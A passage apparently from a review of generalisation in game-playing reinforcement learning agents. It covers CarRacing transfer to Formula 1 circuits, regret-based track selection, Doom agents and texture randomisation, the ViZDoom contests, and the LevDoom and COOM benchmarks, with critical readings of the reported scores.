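where d is the distance to the next waypoint on the track and θ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the track. A car at the waypoint that points the right way earns 1. At a distance of 0.5 and an angle of 30 degrees, it earns 0.61 × 0.87 ≈ 0.53.

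The reward is the same whether the car points 30 degrees too far left or 30 degrees too far right, so the policy can't work out from a single value which way to steer. It has to turn the wheel and use the next reward to see whether that helped. It therefore includes an LSTM to keep track of earlier rewards and actions. Byrd and colleagues observed that the car sometimes left the centre of the track to gain information before correcting its course. The policy was trained using PPO and a penalty for departing from the actions of an expert that had access to ordinary observations. Without this penalty it learned much less well, because leaving the track ended the episode and cut off the rewards.

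In CarRacing, the policy reached 70% of the performance of one that received the state of the game directly. Byrd and colleagues then swapped the game's colours. Over 50 trials each, the policy averaged 775 ± 225 with the original colours and 716 ± 264 with the new ones. These scores use the new reward and can't be compared with the usual 900 mark. The policy has no access to the colours, so they can't have caused the 59-point drop. The difference has a standard error of about 49, so chance is enough to explain it.

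Byrd and colleagues report no scores for the move from 2D to 3D. They describe the driving as optimal and indistinguishable from the expert's in 2D, which is hard to reconcile with the 70%. The policy should transfer anyway, because it receives the same kind of input in both versions. They also used it to steer a simulated robot successfully through scans of two real buildings.

All of this requires the reward at every step of the test. A simulator can supply it, but a real car would need to work out its distance from the next waypoint and its heading relative to the road. A car with that information could tell left from right and use the information directly to steer. Byrd and colleagues calculated the robot's reward from its position relative to recorded waypoints, and they assume a real robot could get this position from a localisation system.

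They propose two ways to manage without the reward. One uses the reward-based policy as a teacher. An image-based student drives in the 3D game and learns to match the action the teacher would have taken in each situation. The student came close to optimal driving within 70,000 steps and needs no rewards afterwards, but it has trained on the 3D images, so its own performance there is not zero-shot.

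The other is to estimate the reward from images, which they tried on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With an estimator trained on 100,000 samples from the image version, the policy scored 736, compared with 836 when it received the true reward. A policy that relied on an estimate of the full state scored 189, about the same as random actions. But the reward estimator is also a network trained on images with one particular appearance, so it can fail, as an encoder can, if the colours change again.

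## New track shapes: from random loops to Formula 1 circuits

Recolouring the grass or replacing the background does not change the track's bends, so an agent that copes with the new visuals can steer as before. Another test keeps the graphics and changes the bends. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) trained CarRacing agents on computer-generated loops and tested them, without further training, on 20 circuits modelled on Formula 1 tracks. Changing only the selection of training tracks raised the same neural network's average score on these circuits from 341 to 534.

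### Training loops and test circuits

The training tracks are Bézier curves, smooth curves whose shape depends on a few control points. For each track, a program picks 12 points at random within a circle around the centre of the playing field and draws a closed loop from them. Most loops have few sharp turns, but occasionally one contains a hairpin or folds so tightly that two stretches of road appear side by side on the screen.

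The test circuits include Monza, Monaco, Silverstone and the Nürburgring. No curve with only 12 control points can reproduce them, so they are new layouts, not just new levels from the training generator. Jiang and colleagues left out the Japanese and Canadian Grand Prix tracks because each overlaps itself.

A lap also takes longer. Training episodes last up to 1000 steps, while the test circuits have these limits:

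| Time limit in steps | Circuits | Score of a car that never moves | Lowest score for a full lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Italy, Monaco, Russia | −150 | 850 |
| 2000 | Brazil, France, Germany, Hungary, Mexico, Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, UK, USA | −200 | 800 |
| 2500 | Bahrain, China, Malaysia, Portugal | −250 | 750 |

The paper's text mentions only limits of 1500 and 2000 steps, but its list of circuits gives 2500 for four of them. The last two columns follow from the usual scoring formula. The 900 mark doesn't apply to F1 scores because the step limits are longer. Jiang and colleagues also dropped the penalty for leaving the playing field, and their agent repeats each action for 8 steps.

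### Regret

A training program could simply pick the tracks on which the agent scores lowest. But a low score may only mean that nobody could do better there, and an agent learns little from an impossible track. Regret measures how much room for improvement a track offers. Write J_θ(π) for the expected return of policy π on track θ, and π* for the best policy on that track. Then

regret = J_θ(π*) − J_θ(π).

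Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) keeps a store of tracks, up to 8,000 in this experiment, and favours those with high estimated regret. It also favours tracks it has not used for a while, because old estimates become unreliable as the agent changes. With the settings for CarRacing, the probability of replaying a track is

0.3 × (its share of the total regret) + 0.7 × (its share of the total time since last use).

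In an invented example, the store holds a gentle loop, a track with a hairpin, and a track with so many sharp bends that even the best driver can finish only part of it before time runs out.

| Track | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret | Share of regret | Episodes since last use | Share of waiting time | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle loop | 930 | 910 | 20 | 4% | 10 | 50% | 36% |
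| Hairpin | 910 | 530 | 380 | 76% | 2 | 10% | 30% |
| Many sharp bends | 480 | 380 | 100 | 20% | 8 | 40% | 34% |

The agent scores lowest on the track with many bends, but the hairpin track has the highest regret. The gentle loop is the most likely choice here because it has gone the longest without being replayed. If all three tracks had gone equally long, the hairpin track would be the most likely choice, at 46%. Regret also determines which tracks stay in the store. Once the store is full, a new track can replace only the one with the lowest replay probability, and only if the new track's estimated regret is higher.

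### How the methods estimate regret and choose tracks

Nobody knows the best possible score on a random track, so the methods need a substitute. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) trains two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, and estimates regret as the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. A third network places the 12 control points one at a time on a 10 by 10 grid and receives this difference as its reward. An undriveable track gives no reward because both agents fail on it. If training goes well, the network produces tracks just beyond the protagonist's ability.

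PLR generates tracks at random and estimates regret from the agent's own predictions. An agent trained with PPO also learns to predict how many points it will still earn, and PLR uses the average amount by which results exceed these predictions over an episode. Unexpected success suggests that the agent can still improve. Jiang and colleagues describe this estimate as highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy. If an agent fails at a hairpin every time and correctly predicts this, the estimate is near zero even if a better driver would score 400 points more.

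Ordinary PLR replays a stored track half the time and otherwise trains the agent on a new random one. Robust PLR has the agent drive new tracks only to estimate regret and updates the policy only on replayed tracks, so the agent learns from half as much driving.

Jiang and colleagues derived this change from game theory. They treat the agent and the track selection as players and consider a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. At equilibrium, robust PLR yields a policy whose worst regret on any track is as small as possible. For ordinary PLR with replay probability p, the worst regret can exceed this minimum by up to 2 × (1 − p) times the range of possible scores. With p = 0.5, that is the whole range, so the bound guarantees nothing. Neither result shows that training reaches an equilibrium, so the F1 test is needed to find out whether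 the robust form helps.

### Scores on the F1 circuits

All the methods in the next table except AttentionAgent trained for 5 million steps, or about 40 million steps of the game because each action was repeated. REPAIRED combines PAIRED's generator with robust replay. The numbers after ± are standard errors over ten training runs, each tested ten times per circuit, so they include variation between training runs, which most of the earlier figures do not. The share in the last column assumes that every episode ran to its time limit, and would be lower if some ended earlier.

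| Method | Mean F1 score | Share of the track covered, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Random tracks | 341 ± 22 | 54% |
| PAIRED | 19 ± 15 | 21% |
| REPAIRED | 293 ± 18 | 49% |
| PLR | 408 ± 12 | 60% |
| Robust PLR | 534 ± 7 | 73% |
| AttentionAgent (one training run) | 477 | 67% |

Robust PLR beat ordinary PLR by 126 points although it learned from half as much data. The paper's explanation is that training on unselected tracks pushes the agent towards policies that do well on ordinary loops but worse on difficult ones.

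PAIRED did much worse than random selection. Its generator found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist could no longer drive the original CarRacing tracks. Adding replay, as REPAIRED does, recovered much of the lost performance, but REPAIRED still scored lower than training on random tracks.

Jiang and colleagues chose their training settings using scores on Italy, Singapore and Germany, so only the other 17 circuits were fully held out. This hardly affects the comparison with training on random tracks, which robust PLR beats by about 186 points on those 17 circuits and 193 on all 20.

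### The comparison with AttentionAgent

AttentionAgent, which steers by the positions of ten image patches, had trained for 8.2 billion steps on the game's ordinary tracks. Jiang and colleagues tested its published weights because retraining it would have cost too much. They state that the robust PLR agent beat it with less than 0.25% as many training steps. That figure seems to count only the half of the steps that the PLR agent learned from, and counting all of them raises it to about 0.5%.

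Robust PLR's 57-point lead over AttentionAgent is less secure than its lead on random tracks. Each agent scored higher on 10 of the 20 circuits. AttentionAgent scored 835 in Monaco, compared with robust PLR's average of 486, but −192 on the US circuit, compared with an average of 381. A car that never moves scores −200 there, so AttentionAgent covered about 1% of the track. Without the US circuit, robust PLR's lead would shrink by about half. A second training run of AttentionAgent might fail on different circuits.

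Jiang and colleagues attribute their agent's gains over AttentionAgent purely to the choice of training tracks, but the two agents also differ in their networks, learning algorithms and training generators. When Jiang and colleagues trained their own network on random tracks, it scored 136 points less than AttentionAgent. Comparing their agent with this random-track baseline isolates the effect of track selection, because only the selection changed.

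### What a shape test adds to a colour test

Jiang and colleagues based their network on the PPO agent that had performed much worse than AttentionAgent when Tang and colleagues changed the colours. After training on well-chosen tracks, the same kind of network scored higher on average than AttentionAgent on the F1 circuits. Selecting tracks by regret gives an agent practice at braking for hairpins, but the grass beside the track is always green, so the method does nothing to prevent visual overfitting. Jiang and colleagues report no test with other colours.

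A failure on an F1 circuit also has different possible causes. The road and grass look familiar, so a car that slides off at a hairpin has probably arrived too fast or turned too late. But a new layout can still produce unfamiliar images. Where a circuit doubles back, a neighbouring stretch of road looks much like the second lane in Tang and colleagues' test, which AttentionAgent left the real lane to follow. This might explain some of its poor F1 scores, but confirming it would require watching the car drive.

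The size of the loss is harder to interpret than in a colour test, where the same tracks in their original colours provide the reference. A score of 534 on the Formula 1 circuits reflects both how unfamiliar the bends are and how difficult they are. An agent trained directly on the 20 circuits would provide an upper reference, but the table doesn't include one.

### Later results on the benchmark

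In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) investigated why PAIRED fails in CarRacing. Early in training, the generator finds tracks on which the protagonist falls behind the antagonist, and the protagonist never catches up. Simple round tracks then produce so much regret that training doesn't push the generator to make harder ones. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still can't drive these round tracks, which the antagonist drives easily. To fix this, they also trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist's actions. They report that their improved PAIRED transfers better than robust PLR, so the score of 19 reflects faulty training more than a weakness of generated tracks in general.

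*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) adds novelty to regret when choosing which tracks to replay. Its method, CENIE, fits a mixture of bell curves to the situations and actions from the agent's recent training. A track counts as novel if driving it produces combinations that are unlikely under this mixture. Regret and novelty each contribute half of the replay probability. The next table compares the paper's Formula 1 scores, from five training runs of about 5.5 million steps, with those of Jiang and colleagues.

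| Method | Jiang and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random tracks | 341 ± 22 | 214 ± 115 |
| Generator that only lowers the agent's score | – | 99 ± 92 |
| PAIRED | 19 ± 15 | 105 ± 132 |
| Robust PLR | 534 ± 7 | 392 ± 28 |
| DIPLR (regret and diversity of tracks) | – | 499 ± 20 |
| Novelty alone | – | 465 ± 42 |
| Regret and novelty | – | 553 ± 32 |

Adding novelty raised the score to 553, which is 161 points above Teoh and colleagues' own run of robust PLR. But that run scored 142 points below the 2021 result for the same method. Measured against the 2021 result, the gain is only 19 points, well within the error, so the improvement depends on which baseline is right.

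The two papers list different time limits for the China, Russia and Mexico circuits, but these three account for only about a seventh of the drop in robust PLR's score, so most of the drop must have another cause. Both groups used the same published code base, so the size of the drop is more surprising. Anyone testing a new method on this benchmark needs a baseline that reproduces the 2021 score, or an explanation of why the baseline doesn't.

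*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2025 thesis, extends the benchmark to two cars on the same track. The cars train on 12-point loops and are tested on the same 20 Formula 1 circuits. A car earns the full reward for reaching a tile first and half for reaching it second, so the other driver is another source of variation.

Some recent papers test environment design on other tasks. *PACE* (2026) uses mazes and the survival game Craftax, and *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) uses simulated four-legged robots on stairs, slopes and trenches. In the mazes, which method does best again depends on the level. Robust PLR solved 97% of attempts in a maze with 16 rooms and PACE's method solved 73%, but in another maze Robust PLR solved only 46% and PACE's method solved 95%.

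*Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (Ray, 2026) also uses CarRacing, but with tracks whose curvature and obstacles can be adjusted instead of the F1 circuits. Its method gradually raises the maximum difficulty during training, guided by the agent's predictions of its own score. Over five training runs and 500 test tracks, agents trained this way averaged 650, compared with 557 for agents trained on tracks drawn at random from the full range of difficulty. Agents trained with a steady rise in difficulty averaged 617, with fewer collisions. Three other, more elaborate methods, taken or closely adapted from earlier work, scored between 500 and 528, below random selection. The test tracks come from the same range as the random training tracks, and the agent receives the curvature and obstacle settings as inputs, so this is an easier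 test of generalisation than the F1 circuits.

### Transfer between two customised circuits

In *Transfer Learning for Customized Car Racing Environments*, Arockiaraj, Chang and Yee (2026) trained agents on one track (the source) and tested them on another with much tighter turns (the target). Each track had a fixed level seed. They compared PPO with SAC and DDPG, two other standard algorithms for continuous control, and with Dreamer, an earlier version of the agent that later obtained diamonds in Minecraft. Each agent trained for 1 million steps on the source track. Fine-tuning, or further training on the target track, lasted about 300,000 steps.

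| Algorithm | Source track | Target track, zero-shot | Target track, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | over 900 | about 500 | about 915 |
| PPO | about 550 | about 400 | similar to zero-shot |
| SAC | about 500 | about 350 | similar to zero-shot |
| DDPG | about −84 | no meaningful progress | – |

Dreamer lost about 400 points on the new track. In a video of the zero-shot test, the car skids onto the grass at a sharp U-turn and later drives off in the wrong direction. The fine-tuned agent takes the same turn cleanly. Its score of 915 shows that the new track is driveable, so the zero-shot drop came from what the agent had learned.

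The benefit of the earlier training is less clear. Dreamer had learned the source track from scratch in about 200,000 steps, fewer than it was given for fine-tuning. Arockiaraj and colleagues don't report results for an agent trained only on the target track, which would show whether starting from the old policy saved time.

They also changed the car's handling on the source track, one property at a time, and continued training. Dreamer kept its score when they doubled the maximum acceleration or weakened the brakes, and scored slightly lower when they increased the grip on grass. PPO coped with the higher acceleration but scored lower with the weaker brakes. It scored much lower with more grip on grass, and further training lowered its score again.

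These results come from one source track and one target track, so they can't separate the effect of tighter turns from the quirks of those two loops. The scores are approximate and have no error estimates. PPO had also trained only briefly. By comparison, the intact PPO agents of Ricciardi and colleagues averaged 829 after 5 million steps. Arockiaraj and colleagues fixed the training track because they believed the algorithms needed an unchanging environment to learn. But the CarRacing agents in the earlier sections learned even though each episode used a new random track, and training on only one track does little to encourage an agent to learn anything that would help on another.

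## Doom with new maps, textures and difficulty levels

A new map in Doom changes more for an agent than a new track does in CarRacing. The CarRacing camera is above the road, so the agent can still see the next bend on a new track. A Doom agent sees only what is in front of it and has to explore to find anything else. On a new map, the corridors lead elsewhere, the walls look different and enemies appear in unfamiliar places.

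### Ten training maps and three test maps

In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) trained an agent called Arnold for deathmatches, in which a player tries to kill as many opponents as possible. The opponents were bots built into the game. They trained Arnold on ten maps and tested it on three others. They also randomised the textures of the training maps (the images that cover the walls, floors and ceilings).

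Arnold consists of a navigation network, which explores and collects items, and an action network, which fights. The action network also estimates from the image whether an enemy is in view. During training the game engine supplies the correct answer, but in the test the network has only the screen. If it detects no enemy, or if Arnold has run out of ammunition, the navigation network takes control. New textures could therefore spoil Arnold's aim, or make the action network mistake a piece of wall for a monster, so that Arnold fights when it should be exploring.

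Lample and Chaplot ran Arnold for 15 minutes on each map, with and without the navigation network. The table gives averages per map.

| | Training maps, action network only | Training maps, both networks | Test maps, action network only | Test maps, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items collected | 52.9 | 92.2 | 62.3 | 94.7 |
| Kills | 43.0 | 66.8 | 32.0 | 43.0 |
| Deaths | 15.2 | 14.6 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
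| Suicides (included in deaths) | 1.7 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Kills per death | 2.83 | 4.58 | 3.12 | 6.94 |

The full agent had more kills per death on the test maps than on the training maps, so its generalisation gap on that measure is negative, but it made 36% fewer kills. Its deaths also fell, which could mean that Arnold met fewer opponents on the test maps. Lample and Chaplot also note that the test maps have fewer stairs and changes of height, which are hard for Arnold because it never learned to look up or down. The comparison therefore reflects both Arnold's ability to cope with unfamiliar maps and the difficulty of the maps.

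The comparison between the two versions of Arnold is more direct because both played on the same test maps. Adding the navigation network raised the number of kills from 32 to 43 and more than doubled the kills per death, so what the network had learned about exploring still helped on maps it had never visited.

Researchers could separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty by training several agents, each on a different set of ten of the 13 maps. They would then compare each map's scores between agents that had trained on it and agents that had not. This would take a lot of computing time, since training one complete agent took up to a week.

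Lample and Chaplot also report that Arnold outperformed human players when they played against each other, with 1.33 kills per death to the humans' 0.49. Arnold had trained on the map used in these games, so the result is weak evidence of how it compares with people on an unfamiliar one.

### Fixed and random textures

Lample and Chaplot say that randomising the textures improved generalisation, but they give no scores for a version of Arnold trained without it. Dosovitskiy and Koltun developed another Doom agent in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (2016) and later directly compared training with and without randomised textures.

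Their agent predicts how each possible action will change its health, its ammunition and its number of kills over the next 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. It then chooses the action

a = argmax g · F(o, a, g),

where o is the current observation, F gives the predicted changes and g is a list of weights that expresses the goal. Training compares each prediction with what happened later, so every episode supplies its own correct answers.

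A 2017 talk with the same title includes an example of how the agent chooses an action. Dosovitskiy and Koltun give health and ammunition a weight of 0.5 each and kills a weight of 1. An action with predicted changes of 2, 2 and 1 scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. Another, with changes of 1, −3 and 2, scores 0.5 − 1.5 + 2 = 1. The agent takes the first action, although the second has more predicted kills.

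The texture test uses a scenario called Battle, in which the agent moves through a maze while monsters appear and shoot fireballs. An episode lasts at most one minute of game time. Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained one agent with fixed textures and another with random ones, then counted each agent's kills on textures from training and on new ones.

This design gives four scores, because each of the two agents is tested on both familiar and new textures. For the agent trained with fixed textures, the difference between its two scores is the generalisation gap. The difference between the agents' scores on new textures is the benefit of randomisation. If both agents face the same familiar textures, the difference between their scores there would show how much randomisation lowers performance. An agent that has to cope with many appearances may learn more slowly, and testing only on new textures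 would not reveal this.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun conclude that random textures led to good generalisation, both to new textures and to new labyrinth layouts. The benefit for layouts is less obvious. It may be because an agent in a maze with fixed textures can use them as landmarks. For example, it might learn to turn left at the brown bricks, which fails when the bricks are somewhere else. Random textures make such landmarks useless, so the agent has to find its way by the openings in the walls, which exist in every maze.

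The same talk reports a test in which the goal changes. Agents trained with random weights for health, ammunition and kills did almost as well on the usual goal as an agent trained only for that goal, and much better on other goals. This test changes the reward rather than the image, so it tests a different kind of generalisation from the texture test.

A program can also generate the layouts. *MazeExplorer* (2019) produces Doom mazes with random textures, so researchers do not have to rely on a few hand-drawn test maps.

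### Features learned from photographs

Texture randomisation requires a training environment whose textures can be changed. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) examines an alternative, in which the agent starts with visual skills that a network has learned from photographs.

The study uses 24 visual skills, such as estimating distance, finding edges and recognising objects. For most of its experiments, a separate large network had learned each skill from 4 million pictures of indoor scenes. The agent receives the network's internal description of the current image instead of the pixels. Reinforcement learning adjusts only a small controller, while the network stays frozen. Ideally, the description keeps what the task requires and drops the differences between the training and test images, so that the controller receives similar input for a familiar room and a repainted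 one.

In Doom, the study compares such agents with an agent that learns from raw pixels, and varies how many textures they train on. The results depend on both factors:

| Textures in training | Agent that learns from pixels | Agents with pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no variation | Fails to generalise to new textures | Generalise to new textures |
| Many textures that resemble the test textures | Highest final performance | Lower final performance |

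The first row isolates the effect of the visual input better than the comparison of Arnold's maps does, because the game and textures are the same for all agents. However, some of the difference could come from the network's design rather than the pretraining, since the pixel agent also has a smaller network of a different type. The study's controls therefore include agents with the same large network but random, frozen weights.

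The second row is evidence against treating pretrained features as a complete replacement for randomisation. If the training textures cover those the agent will meet later, an agent that learns its own features can fit them to the task, whereas frozen features learned from photographs of real rooms may leave out something that matters in Doom.

Tests in scans of real buildings give an idea of the size of the effect. The measure is SPL, which awards an agent

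Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

for each episode, where Sᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the length of the path taken. An agent that always reaches its goal by a route twice as long as necessary would average 0.5. After training in only four buildings, agents with pretrained features and agents that learned from pixels did about equally well there. In new buildings, the average SPL was 0.65 with pretrained features and 0.46 from pixels.

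The pixel agent did worse in the new buildings than a blind agent, which receives the same fixed picture at every step. A blind agent can still learn habits that suit the task, so it is a stricter reference than random play. The study expresses scores relative to it as

(r − r_min) / (r_blind − r_min),

where r is the agent's reward, r_min the minimum and r_blind the reward of the blind agent. A blind agent scores 1 by definition. The same reference would be useful in TakeCover. A blind agent could learn the side-to-side rhythm that Pinto and Tavares described, and its score would show how much of AttentionAgent's result requires any vision at all.

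Not every pretrained encoder helps. In the building tests, features from autoencoders did well in training but exceptionally badly in the test, which fits Tang and colleagues' explanation of the World Models agent's failure in TakeCover. The best features also depend on the task. Features for recognising objects worked well for finding a wooden crate, and features for estimating distance worked badly. The order was reversed for exploring a building. The Doom tests led to the same conclusion.

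In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (2019), Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun found a similar result in driving and shooting games when they added explicit representations, such as depth maps, to the image. Their agents benefited even when a small network predicted these representations imperfectly, and the benefit was clearest in tests of generalisation.

### Contests on unknown maps

Researchers who choose both the training and test maps can favour their own method without meaning to, for instance by adjusting settings until the test scores improve. The second track of the contests described in *ViZDoom Competitions* avoided this problem because the organisers chose the maps and kept them secret, and the entrants submitted finished bots. The bots played in real time at 35 frames per second, so slow bots missed frames.

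In 2016 the first track used one map that the entrants knew in advance, and the second used three new ones. Each track had 12 ten-minute matches, scored by frags (kills minus suicides). Six bots entered both tracks.

| Bot | Known map | Three unknown maps |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold | 413 | 164 |
| TUHO | 312 | 51 |
| 5vision | 142 | 12 |
| ColbyMules | 131 | 18 |
| WallDestroyerXxx | −130 | −9 |
| Ivomi | −578 | −2 |

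The losses of 60% to 92% in the first four rows can't be attributed to unfamiliar maps alone, because the two tracks differed in many other ways. Every bot carried a rocket launcher on the known map but started with a pistol on the unknown maps. Ivomi, in the last row, killed itself 727 times with the rocket launcher on the known map, and its frag count was 576 higher on the unknown maps because it stopped doing so. The unknown maps were also larger and more open, and Arnold's creators used different settings for the two tracks.

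Comparisons within the second track are more informative, because all the bots faced the same maps. Dosovitskiy and Koltun's bot, IntelAct, won with 256 frags, 56% more than Arnold. It had learned nearly all its behaviour on multiple maps, though its rule for choosing weapons was written by hand. IntelAct had the most kills on each of the three maps, but after subtracting suicides, Arnold led on the second by 36 to 32. The organisers' statement that IntelAct surpassed its competitors on all three maps is therefore true only of kills.

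Arnold's ratio of frags to deaths was 32.8, ten times IntelAct's, but this is a poor measure of how well it had learned to see. Its creators had programmed it to crouch all the time, and because no bot could aim up or down, many shots passed over it. The organisers disabled crouching for the 2017 contest. A later version, Arnold4, won the second track that year with a ratio of 1.25. The maps, the opponents and Arnold itself had also changed, so crouching may not account for the whole difference.

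The 2017 contest used five unknown maps, which the organisers drew at random from map packs containing 88. Arnold4 scored 275 frags and a bot called YanShi scored 273. Their scores on individual maps were much further apart:

| Bot | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Map 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold4 | 35 | 49 | 50 | 84 | 57 | 275 |
| YanShi | 55 | 66 | 55 | 56 | 41 | 273 |

YanShi won on three of the five maps. Without map 4 it would have led by 217 to 191, so including that map decided the contest. Another bot, TBoy, made 13 kills on map 4 and 58 on map 5. Scores vary so much between maps that an average over three test maps, like Arnold's in 2016, is a rough estimate of how an agent would do on maps in general.

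The contests show that agents trained on some maps can move, aim and shoot on others. All seven bots in the second track of 2017 scored more than 50 frags. The bots were weaker at anything that required a plan. In 2016 they often circled in one place on the larger maps, didn't pursue opponents who left their view, and didn't try to dodge missiles. The organisers judged that none came close to human ability.

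### LevDoom and its five difficulty levels

*LevDoom* (Tomilin, Dai and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that modifies Doom in steps, whereas a new map introduces all its differences at once. It has four scenarios with five levels each, and higher levels combine more modifications. Level 0 is the original game and level 4 is the most heavily modified version.

In Defend the Center, the agent has a weapon and must survive attacks by approaching enemies. In Health Gathering, it survives by collecting health kits, and in Seek and Slay it hunts enemies. Dodge Projectiles resembles TakeCover and is scored by the number of steps survived, up to a limit of 2100. The table uses the labels from the documentation for the code, also called *LevDoom*, which gives an example for each level.

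| Scenario | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the Center | Gore | Stone wall, flying enemies | Resized flying enemies, mossy bricks |
| Health Gathering | Resized kits | – | Lava, supreme, resized agent |
| Seek and Slay | Shadows | Obstacles, resized enemies | Red, obstacles, invulnerable |
| Dodge Projectiles | Barons | Revenants | Flames, flaming skulls, mancubus |

(For Health Gathering at level 2, the documentation repeats the entry for Defend the Center. This is probably a copying error, since flying enemies have no obvious place in a game about collecting health kits.)

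The levels suit a split in which agents train on levels 0 and 1 and take the test on levels 2 to 4. During training, the agent would meet the original game and versions with a single change, while in the test it would face several changes together. *DoomSuite*, a companion set of environments, lists every version of Defend the Center:

| Level | Versions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Default |
| 1 | Fast enemies; flying enemies; fuzzy enemies; gore; mossy bricks; resized enemies; stone wall |
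| 2 | Gore + mossy bricks; resized + fuzzy enemies; stone wall + flying enemies |
| 3 | Fast + resized enemies + gore; gore + stone wall + fuzzy enemies; resized + flying enemies + mossy bricks |
| 4 | All in one |

With this split, an agent trains on eight versions of the scenario and is tested on seven. Every change in the level 2 and level 3 versions also appears alone at level 1. The test therefore measures whether the agent can handle new combinations of familiar changes, which is easier than handling a texture or monster it has never seen.

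Tomilin, Dai and colleagues report that popular deep reinforcement learning algorithms failed in the modified environments and that higher levels were increasingly difficult. The cause of the drop in scores is harder to establish.

Some of LevDoom's levels change the gameplay as well as the visuals, although its documentation describes them as based on visual modifications. Faster enemies leave less time to react, and obstacles block the agent's path. DoomSuite's description says that new enemy types and obstacles may affect the mechanics, although most of the other changes would not make the game harder for a person. The Farama Foundation's list of *Third-party environments* refers to "visual and gameplay modifications".

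In Dodge Projectiles, replacing one monster with another changes a few pixels but may also change what the monster throws. In the ordinary game, some of a revenant's missiles follow their target. If the scenario keeps this behaviour, the side-to-side movement that works in TakeCover would fail against revenants even if the agent recognised them perfectly.

In an invented example, an agent trained only on level 0 of Defend the Center survives for 1000 steps there, 800 with fast enemies, 950 with resized enemies and 900 with gore. If the three losses added up, it would survive for 650 steps when all three changes occur together, as they do in one version at level 3. Instead, it survives for 300. The separate effects of the changes account for half the loss of 700 steps, and the other 350 must come from interactions between them.

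A researcher would need to test every combination of changes to find out which ones interact. Three changes that can each be on or off give eight versions. The suite contains the default, each change alone, and all three together, but not the three versions with two changes. The pairs are also missing for the other two combinations at level 3, since none of the pairs at level 2 occurs in any level 3 combination. The levels therefore don't build on one another, so a fall in score from level 2 to level 3 can't be traced to one added change.

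The calculation also requires an agent that has not trained on level 1. Otherwise the scores for single changes are training scores, and a small loss may only reflect practice. As with the Formula 1 circuits, training an agent directly on the harder version would show how much of the loss is due to difficulty alone.

Some papers use the word generalisation in another sense. *Gunner*, for example, evaluates the components of a Doom agent in deathmatches, then uses Defend the Center and a version of Health Gathering to test how well the algorithm generalises. If the agent was trained afresh for each scenario, the results show that the learning method works on several tasks, but not that a trained policy can cope with a changed task.

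### COOM and learning one appearance after another

LevDoom's agents stop learning before the test. *COOM* (2023), by Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, adapts the same kinds of modification to continual learning, in which an agent learns tasks one after another and should not get worse at the earlier ones.

Half of COOM's standard sequences use versions of a single scenario, Run and Gun, in which the agent moves through a map and shoots enemies. The longer basic sequence has eight versions: obstacles, green, resized, monsters, default, red, blue and shadows. The shorter one consists of the last four. The short sequence mostly changes colours or the way objects look, while the long one also adds obstacles and changes the agent's view height. Other sequences change the goal as well, for example from hunting enemies to hiding from them.

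The agent trains for 200,000 iterations on each version. COOM rescales the agent's scores so that a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to convergence with the SAC algorithm scores 1.

Forgetting is how far success on a version falls between the end of training on it and the end of the whole sequence. It is averaged over every version except the last, which the agent has had no time to forget. If success in the red rooms is 0.9 when training on them ends and 0.3 at the end of the sequence, the fall for that version is 0.6.

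Forward transfer measures whether earlier training speeds up later learning. Write A for the agent's average success while it trains on a version, and B for the average success of an agent that learns the same version from scratch. Then

forward transfer = (A − B) / (1 − B),

averaged over all versions after the first. If the agent from scratch averages 0.5 during its training and the experienced agent averages 0.7, the result is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A negative value means that earlier training slowed the agent down.

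The next table gives results for the sequence of default, red, blue and shadows, averaged over ten training seeds. Fine-tuning continues training on each new version. L2 and EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalise changes to the network's weights, with EWC protecting those that mattered most for earlier tasks. PackNet reserves some weights for each task, and Perfect Memory keeps all earlier experience for further training.

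| Method | Average performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| L2 | 0.71 | 0.01 | −0.28 |
| EWC | 0.69 | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| PackNet | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.89 | −0.01 | 0.30 |

The fine-tuned agent learned new versions faster than one trained from scratch but lost most of its success on earlier versions. The map and goal stayed the same, so a policy that relied on the shapes of enemies and passages should have kept working. The loss is indirect evidence that the network adapted to the colours of the current version. L2 and EWC prevented forgetting, but agents trained with them learned new versions more slowly than one trained from scratch.

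Perfect Memory showed almost no forgetting, so one network can evidently handle all four appearances if it keeps training on all of them. This is close to training with random textures from the start. Much of the trouble with fine-tuning therefore seems to come from the order in which the network receives its experience.

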